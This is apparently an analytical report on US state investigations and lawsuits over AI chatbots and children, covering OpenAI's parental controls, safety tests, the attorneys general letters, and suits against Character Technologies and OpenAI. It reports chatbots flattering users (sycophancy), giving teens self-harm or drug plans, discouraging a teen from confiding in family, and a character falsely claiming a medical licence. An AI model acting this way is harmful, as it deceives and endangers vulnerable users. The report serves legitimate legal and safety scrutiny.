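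OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says parents cannot "read or monitor" their teenager's conversations, or see what the teenager is doing in real time. But in its reply to Florida, OpenAI said it gave parents tools "to monitor their kids' use of AI". The company could answer that monitoring use is different from monitoring conversations, and a state might then ask whether a parent would understand the difference. The June statement is less open to that question because it describes tools to "guide" children's use.

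Linked parents can also receive alerts. When OpenAI's software flags a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review it. If they find a serious concern, the parent gets an email, text or push notification. The alert describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation.

OpenAI has widened the alerts several times. In July 2026 it added notices to parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity, and in August it added alerts about eating disorders. It is also gradually introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

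The help article warns that alerts may miss some concerns but doesn't give a rate. When the eating-disorder alerts appeared, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how often alerts failed, how long they took and how many families had linked accounts. The last number may matter most, because they argue from experience with social media that most families don't understand parental controls or don't adopt them.

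### Advertising and users in distress

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. Its rule for minors is broader than the June statement suggests. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that accounts the company identifies as under 18 get no advertisements, whether or not the advertiser is targeting children. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says that it does not "currently" show them to teens, wording that allows the company to change the rule later.

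The rule relies on the same age signals, so it has the same errors. A 15-year-old whom the system misclassifies as an adult could see advertisements chosen partly from the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, from past ones. A teenager who uses ChatGPT without logging in can also see advertisements, although OpenAI says these are suitable for all audiences. OpenAI also says it keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

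The "trusted human contacts" in the statement probably refer in part to a feature for adults that OpenAI had launched five weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate another adult, who has to accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained staff, who aim to review each case within an hour, then decide whether to send the contact a brief notice. The feature is optional, so it protects only people who set it up in advance. Other users have only the safeguards in the conversation itself, such as ChatGPT suggesting a crisis line.

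In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions on difficult conversations, using a language model to grade whether each answer met OpenAI's policies. The share of compliant answers rose from 27% to 93% on mental health, from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance, and from 87% to 93% on users who express an intention to harm themselves.

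OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the August score doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed three-quarters of distressed users. The figures do suggest that large improvements were possible within a couple of months. A state could use them to argue that OpenAI should have made the changes sooner, and OpenAI could use them to show that it acted once it could measure the problem.

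In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also found problems in tests where researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*. OpenAI responded that harmless conversations can shift into sensitive territory and that its work was continuing, as quoted in Fox 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

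### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, two months after the subpoena, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions within ChatGPT. It applies automatically to users who give an age between 13 and 17 or who OpenAI estimates are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders to take breaks, a study mode that guides students through problems, and stricter rules on how the chatbot talks about itself. Under these rules, it should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

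The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August. It repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 distinct mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to provide a crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe.

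Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The homework reminder was much less effective. In 80 runs with study mode off, the reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in every run. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80% of runs.

Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. The most worrying result for parents was that no parent account received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), a first-hand account of the project, describes one tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert.

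The broader tests produced four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, and the two after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single conversation.

OpenAI disputes the institute's findings. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI had told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The institute replied that it had linked some accounts for longer than that and others for less, and it stood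 by its interpretation.

OpenAI's objection is serious because the accounts that produced alerts had been active for weeks, so the three-hour delay could explain much of the difference that the institute attributed to account history. The institute doesn't report how many of the accounts without alerts were past the three-hour mark, so the size of the effect is unclear. But OpenAI added the delay to its help article only after reviewing the assessment. A parent who linked accounts in August because a child was in crisis would have had no reason to expect several hours without alerts. The delay also has no bearing on the missed crisis referrals, the homework results or the accounts registered to adults.

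The before-and-after comparison is weaker than the individual results. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, and OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The institute also did not measure how often its graders agreed. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, although this would more likely soften its criticism than sharpen it.

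OpenAI's own tests had more favorable results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Both results could be right, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still miss many of the referrals psychiatrists expect.

### OpenAI's position on AI laws

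OpenAI has generally asked for national rules on the safety of advanced AI, so that developers do not face different requirements in each state. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. This would be a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, it made a milder proposal that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Sam Altman was still calling for Congress to pass AI legislation when he visited the Capitol in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Ortutay's report.

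Common rules would also help OpenAI commercially, because competitors would have to pay for similar safeguards. When eight states sued in October, the company responded that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

Neither 2025 proposal included a request for an exemption from ordinary consumer-protection law. A federal rule that overrode state requirements on frontier-model security would not obviously stop New York from suing over a misleading claim about parental alerts, though Congress could write a broader rule.

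OpenAI has been more willing to accept state rules on children. In January 2026 it joined Common Sense Media in backing a proposed California ballot measure that would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and stop targeting advertisements at children. OpenAI already had parental controls and began rolling out age prediction that month, so meeting those requirements would have taken relatively little extra work. The measure also called for independent safety audits, which would have regularly given the state evidence that it now has to seek by subpoena.

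## Warnings in 2025 and the first state suit over a chatbot

State attorneys general had been warning AI companies about chatbots for almost ten months when New York subpoenaed OpenAI. They sent joint letters in August and December 2025, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. The suit came out of an investigation that was well advanced before the December letter, and Kentucky filed it before that letter's deadline, so the letters and the suit were not one steady escalation.

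### GPT-4o and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI supplied some of the states' evidence on sycophancy. After it withdrew the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, it explained in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, how the update had passed its checks. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and it released the update. The testers' comments are probably the most useful part of the post for a state, because they show that OpenAI had some warning before the release.

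On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April at 16. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in its November 2025 response that the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

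Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The Raines' case is about how GPT-4o normally worked, which is worse for OpenAI because it cannot point to its quick withdrawal of the update as a remedy.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The hypothetical teen chatbot used earlier to explain deception had the same flaw, but its maker did not disclose it. Because OpenAI did, a state arguing concealment would have to focus on the period before August 2025.

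### The August and December letters

The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to the chief executives of AI companies about children. Their letter (NAAG, 2025) responded mainly to internal Meta documents approving AI assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". It also mentioned lawsuits over chatbots from Google and Character.AI, but nothing that OpenAI had done.

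| | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 August | 9 December |
| Signatories | 44 (42 states and two territories) | 42 (38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories) |
| Lead states | Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee | Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, West Virginia |
| Recipients | 13 businesses: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI, plus the companion-chatbot makers Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Chai AI and Nomi AI | The same 13 |
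| Main harms | Sexualised chats with children, encouragement of suicide and violence | Sycophantic and delusional outputs, harm to children |
| Safeguards | None itemised | 16 |
| Deadline | None | 16 January 2026 |

NAAG's *Joint Letter to AI Industry Leaders on Child Safety* lists the August leaders, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) confirms the December total of 42, which much of the coverage later applied to the June investigation. Two Democrats and two Republicans led each letter. Ten offices, including California's and Tennessee's, signed only the August letter and eight signed only the December letter, so the membership changed more than the totals suggest. Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin signed neither.

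In the December letter, the attorneys general defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Their examples, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, come from OpenAI's post about GPT-4o. The attorneys general blamed heavy use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.

They defined a "delusional" output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. This definition is much broader than the word's usual meaning and would cover a wrong date in a history answer, although some of the safeguards apply only to potentially harmful outputs.

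The attorneys general listed five incidents involving deaths, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian, evidently Adam Raine. They also cited domestic violence, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. They took most of these cases from press reports, several of them about ChatGPT.

The evidence on children is narrower. All ten examples of harmful conversations with children concern Character.AI, and nearly all come from one report by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group. The group's adult researchers produced these conversations using accounts registered to children, although the letter presents them as reported by parents. Such tests are decent evidence of how Character.AI's chatbots would respond at the time, but they don't show how often real children had such conversations or whether other companies' chatbots behave similarly.

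Some of the 16 safeguards resemble what a consumer-protection case might demand anyway. These safeguards would have companies keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type, notify users who were exposed to harmful outputs, and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, drug use or secrecy from parents in conversations with children. Companies would also test models for sycophancy before release and recall products that they cannot fix. Recalling software is more practical than it may sound, since OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update within days.

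Other demands concern how a company is run:

- Keep decisions about model safety separate from decisions about revenue, and make named executives responsible for harmful outputs.
- Submit models to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review.
- Let academics and civil-society groups test systems before release and publish what they find without the company's approval.
- Log incidents publicly, publish safety results before each launch, and protect employees who raise concerns.

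No ordinary UDAP statute lists such duties, so the attorneys general could write only that inadequate safeguards "may" violate their laws. A state would need a settlement, a court order or a new statute to require an audit.

The companies had no legal duty to reply to the letter, which was not a subpoena. The attorneys general asked them to confirm their commitment by emailing staff in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and to offer times for a meeting. The letter could still matter in court, because a company that received a detailed warning will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the risk.

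Its effect on OpenAI's conduct is hard to judge. In the same month, according to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. It began rolling out age prediction four days after the deadline, but had announced that plan in September.

### California and Delaware's hold over OpenAI

California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI that the other states lacked. The charity that founded OpenAI's business and still controls it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm to attract investors, either attorney general could have gone to court to stop it without having to prove that ChatGPT misled or injured a consumer.

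The two attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, used this position to raise safety. On 5 September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths in California and Connecticut, and said that whatever safeguards had been in place had not worked. On 28 October, Delaware issued a statement that it did not object to the restructuring, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main conditions were:

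1. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
2. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
3. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the charity. It can order the business to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out. Its chair cannot sit on the board of the business.
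4. OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

California also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would continue working to reduce risks to teenagers.

These terms cover much more of frontier development than the subjects reported from the June subpoena. The committee could stop a model because it might help someone build a weapon, even if no consumer had used it yet. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own charity, and at the start the boards of the charity and the company had nearly the same members. The attorneys general have to trust the committee to use its power, or go to court if they think the charity has abandoned its mission. The approach is also hard to copy, since no charity controls Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI.

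Having its own agreement might explain why California stayed off the December letter, except that Delaware signed it.

### Kentucky's case against Character Technologies

On 8 January 2026, eight days before the deadline set in the December letter, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, who had signed both letters, sued Character Technologies in Franklin Circuit Court. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case from a state, although Utah had sued Snap in June 2025 partly over Snapchat's My AI chatbot. Kentucky's was the first state suit to treat a chatbot as the main product.

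Before Kentucky sued, Character Technologies had given the state internal documents under a confidentiality agreement, and the state's lawyers were collecting web evidence by early November. Because of that agreement, the public version of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has many blacked-out passages, including some that appear to be examples of conversations. Kentucky also hired Motley Rice, a private law firm with a leading role in the opioid and social-media litigation.

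Character.AI lets people talk to millions of characters, many created by other users. Kentucky alleges that the company designed the characters to form emotional bonds, and that they exposed minors to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Until late 2025, the service relied on the birth date users typed in to determine their age. A tool that sent parents weekly reports failed if the child changed the email address on the account.

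For its deception claim, Kentucky compares these allegations with the company's promises. In early 2024, the company said on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". That is an ambitious promise for any language model, and Kentucky can challenge it much more easily than a general statement about taking safety seriously, which the company could defend as puffery.

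Kentucky also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They had worked on conversational models at Google, which declined to release the models to the public. Kentucky argues that the founders knew the risks from that work, and quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". Kentucky will need evidence more directly about the product to prove that he expected children to be hurt, because the quotation shows only that he was in a hurry.

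The complaint describes the suicides of a 14-year-old boy who lived in Florida and a 13-year-old girl whose family sued in Colorado, using allegations from the families' lawsuits. The parts that aren't redacted don't identify an injured child from Kentucky, though the redacted passages may contain better local evidence. The deception claim doesn't need such a child, but the unfairness claim would be stronger with one.

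Kentucky makes five claims:

1. Unfair and deceptive practices, under the state's Consumer Protection Act. This is the centre of the case.
2. Unfair collection of children's data, under the same act. Kentucky alleges that the company used children's private conversations to train its model and make money.
3. Breach of the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, which took effect only a week before the suit. Kentucky asks for a declaration and an order covering future conduct, perhaps because the act gives companies 30 days to correct a violation after notice.
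4. Breach of other privacy laws and the state constitution. This looks like the weakest claim, since one of the statutes was written for cloud companies that handle school records.
5. Unjust enrichment, a common-law claim for profits that it would be unfair to keep.

Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, disgorgement of profits, legal costs and $2,000 for each wilful violation. The number of minors' accounts gives a rough idea of the possible total for violations. In October 2026, a group of states, citing Kentucky's complaint, put the number of US accounts with a declared age under 18 at 2.1 million. Kentucky has about 1.3% of the country's population, so its share would be roughly 28,000 accounts. At one wilful violation per account, the maximum would be about $56 million.

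Kentucky asks the court for an injunction against unfair and deceptive acts in the design and promotion of Character.AI, but does not say what age check or filter would be good enough. The December letter was far more specific, though it was not binding.

Character Technologies told the television programme *60 Minutes* in December 2025 that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". Before the suit, it had added a crisis pop-up in October 2024, in December 2024 restricted which characters minors could use, and said in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Kentucky argues that children can still get in with a false birth date, that a feature called Stories still shows minors romantic and violent scenes, and that the company could reverse the changes at any time. Courts generally won't treat a later safety measure as proof of earlier fault, but if the company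 disputes that a safer design was feasible, Kentucky could use the changes to show that it was.

The company and Google settled other suits in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. A settlement with a family doesn't bind a state, so Kentucky's case could continue.

### Pennsylvania's licensing suit

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on a much narrower legal theory. The governor's administration brought the case under a law that forbids people without a licence from posing as medical professionals, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character AI Over Fake Medical Claim*. The December letter, which Pennsylvania's attorney general helped lead, had already raised unlicensed mental-health advice as a possible violation.

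A state investigator posed as a patient with depression. A character called Emilie allegedly replied that she was licensed to practise psychiatry in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom, according to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the state asked the Commonwealth Court to stop such conduct immediately.

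Pennsylvania's case should be easier to prove than Kentucky's, because the main evidence is the investigator's transcript and the state doesn't need internal documents, an injured patient or an expert on adolescent development. The company's best argument is probably that users understand the characters as fiction. According to the Kentucky complaint, the company had chosen to strengthen the disclaimers on characters with titles such as "therapist" and "doctor" instead of banning those characters. Pennsylvania can answer that a disclaimer does little when the character insists it has a licence. Still, a win would affect only false claims to be a doctor and would leave in place most of the design that Kentucky objects to.

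### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several of their offices had been investigating since a family's wrongful-death suit in 2024, which suggests that private litigation did more than the joint letters to start the states' cases.

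*Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the small news site Bot Mutiny's account of the notice, adds that the states had tried to negotiate terms with the company but had not reached an agreement before it filed. Kentucky's was still the only suit by an attorney general, and the account mentions no ruling in that case.

Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but not those brought by governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Kentucky can therefore keep seeking an injunction and ask the court to set a penalty, but it would have to claim the money alongside the company's other creditors. The freeze doesn't ordinarily protect the founders, so the decision to sue them personally may matter more than it did in January.

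Character.AI's users' chat histories are among the assets at stake. *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) reports that by late November, states were trying to stop an auction of these histories, which officials said would include explicit conversations with children. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) put the number of attorneys general at 42. The states want any buyer to verify ages without relying on a typed birth date, limit minors' open-ended chats, remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and let users delete their data before a sale.

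Bankruptcy law gives the states limited help because it requires a privacy ombudsman to review a sale of personal data only if the company had promised customers not to transfer the data. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI's policy made no such promise. The states may have a better argument about children. They say that the service probably recorded many minors as adults for years. They also say that removing names would not make the chats anonymous, because people had told the characters about their jobs, homes and daily lives.

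## Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026, eleven days before New York served its subpoena, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the state circuit court for Highlands County. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state against the company, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that it appeared to be the first of its kind.

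Florida's *Complaint* (2026) is 83 pages long. The defendants are Altman and five OpenAI entities, including the charity that controls the business. The state's lawyers are working on the case with lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm.

Uthmeier announced his first investigation of OpenAI on 9 April, according to Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, and sued less than eight weeks later. Florida's evidence reflects that haste. It comes from press articles, academic studies, OpenAI's own publications and other people's lawsuits, whereas Kentucky had Character Technologies' internal documents before it filed. Florida can open a case with such evidence, but it will need witnesses and documents to win. It may find some of them in the record of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring. Florida cites testimony by a former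 board member from that suit.

### The ten counts

Florida brings ten claims, which lawyers call counts. All of them name Altman except count 9.

| Count | What Florida has to show | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | The practice offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers | No adequate age check, features that encourage compulsive use, too little testing |
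| 2. Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI | Take-it-or-leave-it terms of use |
| 3. Deceptive practices | A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, to their detriment | Marketing about safety and reliability, and a chatbot that talks like a person |
| 4. Unfair practices through a breach of children's privacy law | OpenAI broke COPPA, the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Collection of data from under-13s without parental consent |
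| 5. Negligence | OpenAI owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm | Unsafe design, poor testing, missing warnings |
| 6. Gross negligence | The danger was clear, and the defendants consciously disregarded it | The hurried release of GPT-4o in 2024 |
| 7. Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary users expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and this caused harm | Conversations about suicide and violence, dependence among teenagers |
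| 8. Failure to warn | Warnings about known hazards were inadequate, and this caused harm | No warning that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made a false statement about something material, knew it was false, and consumers relied on it and suffered harm | The claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe |
| 10. Public nuisance | The conduct harmed public health or rights that the whole community shares | The conduct behind the other nine counts |

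Florida wants a permanent injunction against the practices it describes, with specific terms on children's data and misleading claims about risk. It also wants damages, including punitive damages, its legal costs, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under Florida law, a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove that it knew.

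### The consumer-protection claims

The first four counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's UDAP statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, praised the suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* and argued that no law has an exemption for AI. That is right, but the four counts are not equally strong.

Count 3 is the broadest, challenging OpenAI's advertisements as well as its safety claims. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". To rebut these claims, Florida points to a study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, and to court fines against lawyers who cited cases ChatGPT invented. OpenAI can answer that the line about experts is puffery and that ChatGPT has long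 displayed a warning that it makes mistakes, but Florida argues that the advertisements carry no such warning.

Florida also argues that ChatGPT deceives people by saying "I" and mimicking emotion. This argument is riskier because most adults know they are using software. Florida will probably do better if it limits the argument to children and users in distress.

Count 2 looks like the weakest of the four. Florida cites a contract-law test for whether an agreement's terms are unreasonably one-sided, but never identifies such a term. It argues instead that OpenAI misled people about safety, which repeats count 3.

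Count 4 could be the most expensive for OpenAI. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in the state. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. But COPPA applies to a general-audience service like ChatGPT only when the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's data. Florida infers that knowledge from widespread reporting about young users. It also points out that a child can get an account by typing a false birth date, but this arguably helps OpenAI, which may not know that a user who gives a false date is a child.

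Count 4 also delayed the case, because OpenAI argued that it raised a question of federal law and moved the suit to federal court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). On 10 July, Florida asked Cannon to return the case to state court. The state said it had brought no claim under COPPA and was using the federal rules only as a standard of fairness under state law. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

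The federal court agreed with Florida that it had no jurisdiction and returned the case to Highlands County, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 10 September 2026). No judge has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

### ChatGPT as a defective product

Counts 5 to 8 treat ChatGPT as a defective product, roughly like a car with bad brakes, so they would apply even if OpenAI had never advertised. Florida doesn't need to identify a misleading statement for these counts, but it must prove that the defect injured somebody.

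Florida must first establish that ChatGPT is a product, which the state asserts in a single sentence. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and OpenAI can argue that it provides a service or information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando let a family's product claims against Character Technologies proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. The state court does not have to follow that decision, but the distinction would suit Florida's complaints about age checks and features that prolong conversations better than its complaints about dangerous advice.

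Florida attacks sycophancy more often than any other design feature. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also describes the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI safety researcher read the logs and found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages. Florida alleges that ChatGPT also told Brooks to upgrade to a paid plan and that he did so at once, which would connect the flattery to a sale.

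The evidence on addiction and cognitive decline is weaker. In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use it more. Another MIT study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model's help, but using less effort on an essay does not show lasting damage. Several of the studies on teenagers cover AI chatbots in general, so Florida would need separate evidence about ChatGPT.

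Unlike Kentucky, Florida can point to deaths in its own state. It alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025, and a man accused of killing two University of South Florida students in 2026. OpenAI can argue that a killer's own decision breaks the chain of causation. Florida's best reply is that OpenAI foresaw the risk, because it acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The complaint does not identify a Florida child whom ChatGPT injured.

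Florida says that OpenAI could have built and properly tested a chatbot without the "harm-causing features", but the state does not describe this safer design. Experts would have to describe it at trial.

It is also unclear whose losses the state can claim, because injured people normally bring product cases themselves. Florida seeks damages for the state and the general public. Under count 10, it also seeks damages for "severe economic costs" that it does not itemise. States made similar public nuisance claims against opioid companies and obtained large settlements, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far.

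### "Safe by default"

Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) notes that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." Of OpenAI's claims about teenagers, the complaint deals most fully with a LinkedIn post in which the company wrote that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The post was still online on the day Florida sued.

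Florida alleges, to the contrary, that anyone can use the free version without proving their age. It also says that parents receive alerts only if the family has linked accounts, and then only in "limited situations", and that parents can't see what their child has told the chatbot. NE Herald's *Florida sues OpenAI Sam Altman claims ChatGPT put children at risk* (2026) reproduces posts in which Uthmeier wrote that the child, not the parent, controls whether any protections are in place. Florida also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests.

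A parent would probably understand "by default" to mean that the protection works without anyone switching it on. A parent who believes this has less reason to link accounts, and the alerts require linked accounts. The statement could therefore make a family less safe than if OpenAI had said nothing.

OpenAI answers that some protection works by default, and its 1 June reply pointed to age prediction. Florida's allegations leave a real gap by not addressing that system, which was already in use. OpenAI can also argue that "helps" promises assistance, not a result, and that its help pages disclose the limits of its parental controls. A court may give those pages little weight if a parent who saw the advertisement had no reason to look for them.

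The Center's tests are a problem for Florida too, because the group published them in August 2025, before parental controls or age prediction existed. Florida needs evidence about the version of ChatGPT that was available when OpenAI made the claim. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests from the summer of 2026 come closer to that, especially those that used accounts registered to adults.

Count 9, which alleges fraud over the same statement, is harder to prove than count 3. Under count 3, Florida would only have to show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable parent. For fraud, it must normally prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false, and that Floridians relied on it and suffered harm. But Florida alleges only that OpenAI knew "or should have known", which is wording used for negligence.

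### The claims against Altman

Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, courts have generally held a chief executive liable for his company's practice only if he took part in it or had the authority to control it. Before ordering him to pay, they also look for evidence that he knew of the deception or was recklessly indifferent to the truth.

Altman's control should be the easier issue to settle. Florida alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and personally chose which features went into production. Emails and launch approvals could confirm or refute this fairly quickly.

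The 2024 launch of GPT-4o is the most useful episode for showing what Altman knew. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned when Google planned to release a competing model and moved its own launch to the day before. It also alleges that OpenAI spent a week on testing that should have taken months, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If those employees testify to that, Florida will have evidence that he took part in the decision and heard the objections.

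Florida would still have to connect the missing tests to the harm. The team whose work OpenAI compressed evaluates catastrophic risks, not how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy even a year later, so a longer evaluation in 2024 might not have found the problem. Florida could respond that failing to have such a test was itself negligent.

Much of the remaining case against Altman comes from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. Florida alleges that he told OpenAI's board in 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. It also alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling advanced AI and delivered 1% or 2%. These allegations bear on his honesty and on how seriously he took safety, but misleading the board does not amount to misleading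 consumers. The articles Florida relies on are also mostly hearsay until someone testifies.

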